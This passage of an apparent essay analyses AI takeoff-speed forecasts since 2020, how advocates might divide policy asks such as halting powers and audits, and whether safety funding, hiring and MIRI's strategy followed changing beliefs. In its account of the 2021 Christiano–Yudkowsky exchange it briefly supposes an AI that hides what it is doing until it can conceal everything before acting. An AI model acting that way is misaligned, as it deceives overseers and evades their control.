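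This answers the first objection well but only partly answers the charge of capture. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. A newcomer that got that far would still face audits and waits that established companies had years to prepare for. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. Advocates could reduce the risk of capture by asking for auditors that the companies can't choose or dismiss.

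Officials who can halt training in an emergency could abuse that power to punish a company they dislike, or to put a favoured one ahead by halting its rivals. This would be especially dangerous in a sudden takeoff, when one company's systems might give a few people decisive power. The danger would be smaller if halts expired after a month unless a court renewed them, and if they applied to government projects as well as private ones. These safeguards need drafting before an emergency, because they would be hard to write well during one.

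### Small steps, political openings and false alarms

Advocates disagree about whether modest laws make stronger ones easier or harder to pass later. Suppose a strong law has a 20% chance of passing now. If a modest law passes first, that chance falls to 10% if the modest law satisfies legislators, but rises to 35% if it builds expertise and support. Passing the modest law first then improves the strong law's chances if the modest law is less than 60% likely to satisfy legislators.

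State laws offer a little evidence that AI legislation builds on earlier legislation. California required incident reports first, New York shortened the deadline, and Illinois added annual audits. But three different legislatures passed these laws, so the sequence doesn't show that one legislature will return to the subject. A federal law could also override state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz would allow only very narrow exceptions for frontier safety.

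The case for starting small depends on having time for a second step, and in a nine-month takeoff the first law may be the only one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, perhaps after more harmful incidents, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. Drafting bill text now uses far less influence than campaigning for it, and it lets advocates act during a political opening that lasts only a few weeks.

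Advocates who want to create an opening for policy may do better with a conditional warning, which names a measurable trigger and the action that should follow, than by announcing that takeoff is imminent. Suppose an advocate gives takeoff a 20% chance within a year. The announcement would do 10 units of good if it came true but lose 4 units of future influence if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2. A conditional warning might do only 7 units of good but lose just 0.5 if the trigger never came, for an expected value of 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +1.0. If the chance of takeoff within the year rose to 50%, the announcement would be worth 3.0 units, but the conditional warning would still be slightly better at 3.25.

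### Dividing ten asks

An advocate might have 15 units of influence and ten policy proposals that would together require 30. The invented scores below show how much good each proposal would do in a nine-month and a ten-year takeoff, adjusted for the chance of winning it in time. The last column shows which combination of proposals would do the most good for 15 units, at 30% and at 70% credence in a sudden takeoff.

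| Ask | Main case | Good if sudden | Good if gradual | Cost | Worth choosing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt training | Sudden | 10 | 5 | 6 | 70% |
| Wait before using new models for research | Sudden | 4 | 2 | 4 | Neither |
| Evaluators inside labs | Both | 7 | 6 | 3 | 30% and 70% |
| Working US–China hotline | Both | 4 | 4 | 1 | 30% and 70% |
| Audited compute reports | Both | 5 | 7 | 3 | 30% and 70% |
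| Incident reports with whistleblower protection | Gradual | 2 | 5 | 1 | 30% and 70% |
| Verification of chips | Gradual | 3 | 8 | 5 | Neither |
| Technical standards | Gradual | 1 | 6 | 2 | 30% |
| Annual audits | Gradual | 0 | 6 | 2 | 30% |
| Liability | Gradual | 0 | 5 | 3 | 30% |

Chip verification counts as a gradual-takeoff measure here because it would seldom be ready in time for a sudden takeoff, even if it would be useful then. The advocate chooses four asks whether their credence in a sudden takeoff is 30% or 70%. One is incident reports, chosen mainly because they take little influence to secure. The remaining influence goes to standards, audits and liability at 30% credence, and to the power to halt training at 70%.

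That power is the most valuable ask in a sudden takeoff, but it takes so much effort to win that it is worth choosing only when credence in a sudden takeoff is above about 60%. If the effort required fell from 6 to 3, it would replace liability even at 30%. The leading labs' support may already have reduced the effort, and good safeguards against abuse would also reduce it. An advocate who leaves it out for now can still draft the text and find sponsors.

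The scores treat each ask as independent, which favours those that take little effort to win. If a wait before using new models can't be enforced without audited compute reports, the reports' score should include some of the wait's benefit, and the advocate should seek the reports first. Several groups could also divide the list. One with contacts in national security might push for the hotline and the power to halt training, while a group of lawyers works on audits and liability.

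## How beliefs about takeoff speed have changed since 2020

The best use of money, careers and political influence depends on how likely a sudden takeoff is, so it matters whether informed people have changed their minds about it. The published record of their views comes mostly from individual researchers and one forecasting group. It starts with Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI criticized alignment researcher Paul Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff.

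| Date | Whose view | How they measured takeoff | View of takeoff speed | View of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | Christiano | Growth of world output | Gradual | Not part of the measure |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | Growth of world output | Sudden | Not part of the measure |
| 2023 | Davidson | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 25% chance of under a year | AGI in 2040 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Coding automation to superintelligence | About a year | Superintelligence in 2027 |
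| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder to ASI | 30% chance of under a year, 60% of under three | Full coding automation in mid-2032 |
| October 2026 | AI Futures Project forecasters | Automated Coder to TED-AI | Medians of 9–18 months | Automated Coder slightly before mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |

None of these entries speaks for the whole field, and almost every one uses a different measure.

### The argument in 2021

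Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% when Christiano wrote. The definition does not specify when this would happen.

Christiano reasoned that slightly weaker AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the technology can have almost none of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of people's effect on their surroundings. In his view, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. He also argued that regulation would limit the impact of weaker systems,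 since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little when approval takes months. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

In his essay, Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this was a reason AI might differ from evolution, but not evidence that progress would be smooth.

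Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how a slow takeoff affects the timing of AI's impact. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Counting from 2021, people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected large impacts later than people who expected a fast one.

In 2021, a member of the effective altruism community who had believed in a fast takeoff for years wrote of being at least half-persuaded that it would be slow, with many competing developers. The fast-takeoff view had suggested concrete priorities, but the writer now worried more about companies cutting corners to compete and had much less idea what to do. One reply said that technical alignment research was a top priority either way, because even a ten-year takeoff might be too short to solve the problem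 from scratch. The post shows that the gradual view was winning converts, but not how many. It also treated slow takeoff and many competing developers as a single view, though a slow takeoff could still have a single leader.

### From Davidson's model to *AI 2027*

Davidson's 2023 model replaced historical analogies with inputs that people could estimate and change. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks. It then uses an estimate of how much more effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AI needs to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them.

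Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. With updated figures, the model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. This earlier arrival date doesn't imply an equally large change in Davidson's view of takeoff speed. Davidson also didn't claim that the model was a good guide to progress after AI research is fully automated, which is most of what other forecasters mean by takeoff.

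*AI 2027* made a takeoff of about a year familiar to a much wider audience, but not all of its authors expected one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests thinking of it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Other members of the team had later medians and also expected automation to progress more slowly.

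The timing was also hard to change once the story was written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland says that making takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The team's takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones, but its main purpose was to explain the authors' reasoning. The year-long takeoff is therefore better evidence of what the authors found plausible than of their average belief.

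### A large change in dates and a smaller one in speed

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model can be compared unusually cleanly with its predecessor, because the group ran both from the same starting point to the same endpoint, using Lifland's estimates. In the new model, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence had a 38% chance of being at least as fast as the old model's median, compared with 50%, by definition, in the old model.

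The forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved far more, from January 2027 to December 2031 with median inputs. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The group attributed the change in its timelines more to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. The forecast takeoff slowed mainly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

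The model's simulation gave a 43% chance of going from the Automated Coder to ASI within three years. Lifland raised this to 60% by judgement, partly because the model left out the automation of chip design and production. This 17-percentage-point adjustment is larger than the 12-point difference between the two models.

### Why arrival moved closer while takeoff lengthened

In April 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. In its August update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again but predicted a somewhat slower takeoff than before.

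The August dates drew on a new method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Extrapolations of AI revenue and of the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates.

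Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a shorter doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized the sample size, coarse questions and framing of one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report.

The forecast takeoff became longer for a different reason. In the earlier model, AI benefited from better algorithms before a new AI system had been trained with them. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

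The doubling example from the first section shows why this mostly affects fast takeoffs. In its fast case, where each doubling of uplift takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the tenth doubling takes less than four days. A company could hardly train and test a new frontier model that quickly. If every doubling needs at least a month for training, the ten doublings take 13.6 months instead of 9.7. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the one-month minimum makes no difference.

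Some of the changes in August pointed to a faster takeoff. Early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to expect research taste to improve faster. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, worried that the model left out factors that could slow takeoff or speed it up. Halstead set a minimum of six months on a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, in case research has unmodelled steps that can't be rushed. Halstead also set a maximum of two, five or ten years on most of the simulated takeoffs, because AI might speed up chip production as well.

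The group also made its forecasts' assumptions consistent. Its materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some forecasters had assumed no such slowdown. Since August, all of the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects strict regulation would expect a longer takeoff than these forecasts give.

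### Current forecasts

Gan records the AI Futures Project's forecasts as of 25 October 2026. The median forecasts for the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI (AI at least as good as top human experts) range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

A forecaster with a nine-month median gives a 50% chance to a takeoff of nine months or less, well above the 30% credence in a fast takeoff used in many earlier examples. Even that forecaster may give a 10% chance to a takeoff lasting several years. The forecasters disagree much more about how long a slow takeoff could last than about how long a typical one would.

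These medians do not show that takeoff forecasts have shortened since December. Lifland's December odds implied a median of between one and three years to reach ASI, whereas these medians are for TED-AI, an earlier milestone. The same beliefs could therefore produce both forecasts.

### Does faster AI research mean a faster takeoff?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect much new evidence about takeoff within a year. Some arrived in October 2026, when *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one part of research taste. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

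The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard. Leading models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn added the recent trend to the AI Futures Project's simulation with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the share of runs in which better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

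Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and their other results are good reasons for caution. The quality of the models' final answers doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved the efficiency of the two models tested this way, though on only four problems. The test also gave the models their problems, so it didn't measure how well they choose worthwhile ones, which is a large part of research taste.

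The result also depends on how much of the research AI does. In a separate economic model that uses the measured trend, progress in algorithms is self-sustaining across most of the plausible range of inputs if AI does all of a lab's research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

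In the Bot Mutiny account described earlier, METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast relied on an estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are about right, AI was already noticeably speeding up its own development before anyone had an Automated Coder. However, both estimates cover only Anthropic.

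They also leave open whether the acceleration will speed up. Suppose the pace of progress doubled over the year ending in October 2026. The next doubling will end in June 2027 if it takes 0.7 times as long, or in December 2027 if it takes 1.2 times as long. A single estimate of the pace in autumn 2026 is consistent with both paths.

METR's finding doesn't settle the 2021 argument either. Christiano expected weaker AI to have large effects first, and faster research at Anthropic fits that expectation. But Yudkowsky had predicted that people would be able to find precursors to any fast takeoff in hindsight. A surge in world output before superintelligence would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view.

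Figures on automation mainly concern when takeoff might start. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March. The paper concludes that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

### One shift, several, or a new meaning of "slow"?

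Surveys could show whether opinion in the wider field has moved, but well-known ones often focus on when advanced AI will arrive rather than on takeoff speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about AGI timelines, AI's overall impact and near-term progress. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year gap doesn't show that respondents expected a very slow takeoff, because their answers changed greatly with the wording of the questions.

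Beliefs about takeoff speed have changed direction several times since 2020. Some people moved towards expecting a gradual takeoff around 2021. *AI 2027* then drew attention to a fast one, and later models from the AI Futures Project, which published it, moved part of the way back towards a gradual one. The evidence on research taste now points towards a faster takeoff again. Only the changes within the AI Futures Project have been quantified, and many of those came from changes to the model.

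The meaning of "slow" has also changed, so a person could have switched sides since 2021 without changing their expectations. If coding is fully automated in January 2028 and superintelligence arrives in January 2031, with the economy growing by 4% a year until then, takeoff is slow when measured by the time between AI milestones but fast by Christiano's definition, which is based on economic growth. If AI instead doubles world output between 2027 and 2031, then goes from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in nine months, takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but fast by the newer measure.

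Individual credences may not be very stable either. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first claimed a position between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, the commenter said they expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later, which implies a longer takeoff, and that these views weren't very stable. A survey that asked for dates for both milestones, and separately for the time between them, would reveal such inconsistencies. Repeating it every year with the same wording would show whether beliefs about takeoff were changing.

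## Whether funding and hiring followed beliefs about takeoff

If funders had acted on these changing beliefs, they should also have changed the kinds of work they funded, though with a delay, since a funder may need months to investigate a grant and an organization may need a year to hire. A funder that came to expect a sudden takeoff would spend more on tools that labs can use at once and less on doctorates and long negotiations. A larger total budget would not be enough to show that beliefs about takeoff had affected funding, because the funder could have come to care more about AI or had more money.

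Two earlier examples suggest how large a change to look for. With square-root returns, a funder whose credence in a fast takeoff rose from 30% to 50% should raise fast takeoff's share of its spending from 15.5% to 50%. Its total spending should change much less. In the saving example, a rise in credence from 30% to 70% increased early spending by about 40%.

Several other things have affected the field's money and staff, and some of them would have left similar traces.

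| Rival cause | When | How it differs from a change in takeoff beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter timelines | 2017, 2022–2023 and 2025–2026 | Favours quick work even if takeoff will be long |
| New wealth | 2021–2022 and 2025–2026 | Raises spending on unrelated causes too |
| ChatGPT and later capability gains | From November 2022 | Gives researchers new systems to study, whatever they expect next |
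| The collapse of FTX | November 2022 | Cuts spending on unrelated causes too |
| More applicants | Mostly since 2022 | Changes which projects funders see, but not which of two similar projects they prefer |
| Political openings | From 2023 | Expands policy work wherever officials become interested |

### The money, year by year

The clearest recent figures come from Coefficient Giving, which reports its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building since 2024. The earlier figures in the table, which cover different kinds of work, come from people who added up entries in public grant records. The last column shows all of SFF's giving, including grants to other causes.

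| Year | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | What that figure includes | SFF, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1 million | Technical safety | Not yet founded |
| 2017 | $43 million | Technical safety | Not yet founded |
| 2021 | $82 million | Technical safety | $19 million |
| 2022 | $73 million | AI safety | $18 million |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety | $42 million |
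| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building | $24 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building | $35 million |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security and field-building | $20–40 million, as first announced |

Much of the jump between 2023 and 2024 probably comes from the change in definition. Technical safety grants for 2024 in the public database total about $28 million. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its technical safety team's grants for that year at $40 million and expected more than $130 million in 2025. The $168 million also covers security and field-building. The three totals for 2024 describe the same funder, but the largest is six times the smallest.

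Single large grants also distort the totals for the early years. One grant to OpenAI accounts for $30 million of the $43 million in 2017. Some grants cover several years of work, so the total can fall from one year to the next even if funders' beliefs haven't changed. The recorded total fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2023, a period when ChatGPT led many people to believe that advanced AI was closer.

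FTX's collapse may explain part of the weakness in funding after 2022. Its charitable fund had given AI safety between $19 million and $32 million that year, depending on the count. Jacco, who compiled grants from funders linked to effective altruism, at first found a steady decline in giving since 2022. A reader calculated from those figures that grants for long-term and existential risks fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for global health fell by 9% and animal welfare by 23%. Beliefs about AI takeoff are unlikely to explain the fall in animal welfare grants. When Jacco later added more funders, the overall decline disappeared.

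Coefficient Giving's AI commitments recently more than doubled twice, and so did its biosecurity grants, which rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, because people worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. But Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare, which suggests that having more money explains a good part of the growth in its AI funding.

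Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. That growth explains only part of the rise in its AI commitments, which more than doubled. On these rounded figures, AI's share of the total rose from about a quarter to about a third, so the funder also gave AI a higher priority.

Its stated reasons for the increase concern when transformative AI will arrive and how much money new donors will bring. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress, AI that can write software by itself, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience of using AI. These are all reasons to expect shorter timelines and might also make someone expect a faster takeoff, but the explanation doesn't mention takeoff speed.

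The timing of funding in 2026 also fits beliefs about arrival dates better than beliefs about takeoff speed. Coefficient Giving (2026) said in a recruitment notice that spring that it planned to allocate around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. By the autumn, it was on track to exceed that sum in AI alone. It committed $352 million in August, the same month the AI Futures Project predicted a slightly earlier arrival and a somewhat slower takeoff. This is weak evidence, because Coefficient Giving must have started investigating many of those grants earlier, and its staff may not share the AI Futures Project's views.

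An analysis of SFF's 2025 recommendations sorted 89 organizations by the work they had done in the previous two years. About $29 million of the $34 million recommended went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and the rest to causes such as fertility and forecasting. Many organizations work in more than one area, so the AI estimate is the midpoint of a range from $28 million to $31 million. The analyst had the impression that SFF used to spend more on nuclear war and general resilience to catastrophes. That shift fits a growing concern about AI, but sorting by cause can't show which takeoff scenarios the AI projects were for.

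### From theory to experiments

The best record of what safety researchers have worked on is a 2026 history of the field's research directions. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organizations, with a date, actor, research direction and source for each. It groups the directions into four families and gives each family's share of events in each period.

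The foundations and strategy family includes agent foundations, forecasting, research on how AI could learn human values, and broad reasoning about humanity's long-term risks. Its share fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety's share rose to about 60%. This family includes evaluations, AI control, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system as it works).

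Some of these percentages are based on very small counts. The first period contains only nine events, so 67% is six events in nine years. The last contains 82 events, excluding grants, so 6% is about five events in two and a half years. By this measure, work on foundations became more frequent, and its share fell because everything else grew much faster. Even this is uncertain, because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly and warns that the counts reflect the table's coverage rather than the amount of activity.

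Theory's share could have fallen because funders and researchers came to expect a gradual takeoff. If takeoff is gradual, today's systems are more likely to resemble the dangerous ones, and researchers can correct their methods as AI improves. Experiments on current models then look more useful than a theory of idealized agents. But a gradual takeoff also gives reasons to fund theory, because theorists have time to finish and, Shlegeris argues, companies do more of the practical work themselves. A funder could equally well abandon theory because it had come to expect a takeoff too early or too fast for theory to help.

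Other explanations don't involve takeoff. Large language models gave researchers something to experiment on. Newcomers trained in machine learning already knew how to run such experiments, and funders could judge the results more easily than they could judge philosophy. Two older institutions also left the area when Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and MIRI turned to policy.

Research can leave the safety field by succeeding, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. This method trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and companies adopted it to improve their products. A keyword search found 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, though the search also picked up work that few people would call safety research. If takeoff will be gradual, safety funders should leave such work to companies. The history lists no grants specifically for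 it in any year, so there is no sign that funders withdrew.

Policy grants may have grown much less than one of the history's series shows. In that series, they rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. This rise looks like better evidence that funding followed beliefs about takeoff, because more policy work suits a gradual takeoff and over half of the increase came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. However, the series seems to leave out a five-year, $55 million grant from 2019 that founded a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Spreading that grant evenly over 2019–2023 would add $11 million to each year and reduce growth between 2020 and 2023 from twelvefold to about 2.4-fold.

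The records are particularly thin for recent years. The individual grants listed in the history for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, including government programmes, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. One of Jacco's readers estimated that Coefficient Giving's public database was missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The history also stops just before Coefficient Giving announced its $160 million for Resolution, so it would not show any return to theory in the second half of 2026.

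### Counting the people

One researcher estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 100 on other AI safety work, mostly policy and advocacy. The same researcher's 2025 estimates were 600 and 500. By these estimates, the non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45%.

Non-technical hiring sped up around 2023, when ChatGPT had made officials curious and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. One would expect this change if the field had decided that governments would have time to act, but an advocate who still expected a sudden takeoff would also have had good reason to hire then.

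The counts are also rough. The researcher found organizations using an AI search tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A member of one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the 10 listed. A member of a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. Other readers pointed out missing Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside safety organizations.

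Government hiring has the clearest starting date, since none of the bodies involved existed before 2023. The 2025 count includes about 75 people at UK AISI, 50 at the EU AI Office and 10 at the equivalent US centre, together about an eighth of the total. Governments created these jobs, so the hiring reflects political openings more than safety funders' priorities, although some funders had spent years trying to create those openings.

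Changes at the labs are harder to see because the 2023 estimates are too wide to show much about growth. They put technical safety staff at 10–40 at Anthropic and 5–20 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2025 count gives roughly 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI's best-known change was a cut. In July 2023 it promised 20% of its compute over four years to a team working on superintelligence alignment, but it disbanded the team ten months later after both its leaders left. Disagreement inside a company can evidently change safety staffing faster than a new forecast does.

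Training programmes have grown quickly even though they are better suited to a gradual or late takeoff. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It doubled its staff in six months and planned to double it again in the next six. A funder preparing only for a nine-month takeoff in 2027 would be unlikely to make this grant. A funder might make it if it were preparing for several scenarios, or if it expected funding to grow so much that more capable recipients would be needed.

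Coefficient Giving gave similar reasons for its own hiring as for its grants. In a spring 2026 notice, it sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists, citing short timelines and a lack of staff. Its short-timelines team was among those hiring.

Hiring also depends on how many senior researchers are available to supervise. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organization with plenty of money may still turn away promising applicants. Its headcount might then stay flat for a year after its leaders change their minds about takeoff.

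### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI is a good test case because it has publicly explained its decisions for many years. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, was arguing for a sudden takeoff in 2021, and MIRI doesn't cite a change of view about takeoff speed in any of the explanations below. The table shows how much MIRI's work changed anyway.

| Period | Main work | MIRI's reasons | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
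| 2017 | New research that needed engineers | Shorter timelines, more money | $1.9 million |
| 2020 | End of the main push on that research | Progress too slow for the time available | $7.7 million |
| 2021–2022 | Search for better plans | No approach that its leaders trusted | $5.4 million in 2022 |
| 2023–2024 | Policy and communications | Slow alignment research, GPT-4, a more receptive public | $5.6 million projected for 2024 |
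| 2025 | A book for the public and a draft international agreement | Belief that the world must stop the race to superintelligence | $7.1 million |

The 2017 change is the clearest case of a belief leading to a plan. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff gave a moderately higher probability to AGI arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They concluded that fewer new organizations would have time to enter the field, which made relationships with existing labs more important, and that AGI was more likely to resemble current machine learning, which changed the research worth doing. But MIRI said it had already been moving toward both changes for other reasons.

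That December, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to reach $3.5 million in 2019. Large donations had made this possible. A year later, Soares (2018) gave the same mixture of reasons in *2018 Update*. He was alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning, MIRI had more money, and its new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas its earlier work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. By then MIRI had added only two of the ten.

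Spending peaked in 2020, three years after beliefs changed, and part of that year's spending went to moving staff during the pandemic. A study of only the first 12 months after the change would have missed most of the effect.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly given when he expected AGI. Expecting AGI soon had been a reason to hire for this research in 2017, and was now a reason to give it up. Some staff left, and spending fell by almost a third by 2022. An organization that expects AGI soon can therefore spend less if it has run out of plans it believes in.

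MIRI then moved to policy. Its new chief executive, Malo (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. One colleague disagreed with the new strategy and argued that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium and long term, and that over the next one to three years, persuading decision-makers at labs would achieve more than seeking regulation.

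MIRI attributes its move from theory to policy to disappointment with research and a political opening. A simple classification by topic would count this as a move towards gradual takeoff. But MIRI's main policy aim, an international halt to the race for superintelligence, also makes sense for people who expect a sudden takeoff, since a halt would have to be in place before one began. The fall in foundations research across the field could have causes similar to those MIRI gives.

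MIRI's donors may not have followed it into policy work. MIRI (2024) didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund policy work. It could wait to find out because large gifts in 2020 and 2021, partly from cryptocurrency fortunes, had left it with about two years of reserves. For several years, its spending depended more on donors' beliefs in 2021 than on their current beliefs. MIRI (2025) sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. It raised about $3.4 million, with just over $1.8 million from supporters and $1.6 million in matching funds. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in the same year.

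### A way to test whether grants follow beliefs

Nobody seems to have published the count of effort by timeline that Delaney suggested, or a similar count by takeoff speed. MIRI's history shows why a count by subject would not be enough. A better count would estimate how useful each project would be in several takeoff scenarios.

Researchers could score every grant from 0 to 10 for a nine-month and a nine-year takeoff, each with an early and a late start. The scores below for grants made in late 2026 are invented.

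| Project | 9 months, from 2028 | 9 years, from 2028 | 9 months, from 2036 | 9 years, from 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for a lab | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Doctoral scholarships | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Draft law on emergency powers | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Comparing columns with the same start date isolates the effect of takeoff speed. The scholarships look like a strong bet on gradual takeoff if takeoff starts in 2028, but hardly look like one if it starts in 2036, because the students will have graduated by then. A funder that cancelled them after shortening its timelines might not have changed its mind about speed. The draft law has the same scores for both start dates, so a decision to fund more such work would be much better evidence of what a funder believes about takeoff speed.

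Manifund lists 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. At 20 minutes each, one person could score them in about 75 hours. Two people should score each grant separately, without seeing the funder's name or the date, so that they don't read a known change of strategy into the descriptions. They should spread multi-year grants over the years they cover, and report results by number of grants and by dollars, since one very large grant can dominate a year's dollar total.

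Random scoring mistakes would make a real change look smaller but need not hide it. Suppose a funder's true share of grants for fast takeoff rose from 16% to 50%, and the scorers misclassified one grant in five at random. The measured share would rise from about 30% to 50%.

The test also needs a record of what the funder believed. Published forecasts are a poor substitute, because grantmakers may disagree with them. Once a year, each grantmaker could record how likely they think a nine-month takeoff and a nine-year takeoff are, assuming a fixed start date, and separately forecast that date. Researchers could then check whether grants changed over the next one to three years. Opinion on takeoff has gone back and forth while money and AI capabilities have mostly grown, so it would be hard to explain grants that also reversed direction by growth alone.

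Applications that the funder rejected would be the most useful evidence. If twice as many people propose monitoring tools, a funder will probably support more of them even if its priorities stay the same. But if it used to accept a fifth of the good proposals for monitoring tools and now accepts half, while accepting a smaller share of equally good proposals for scholarships, its priorities have changed. Outsiders can't see these decisions, so a funder would have to run this part of the test itself or give a researcher confidential access to its files.
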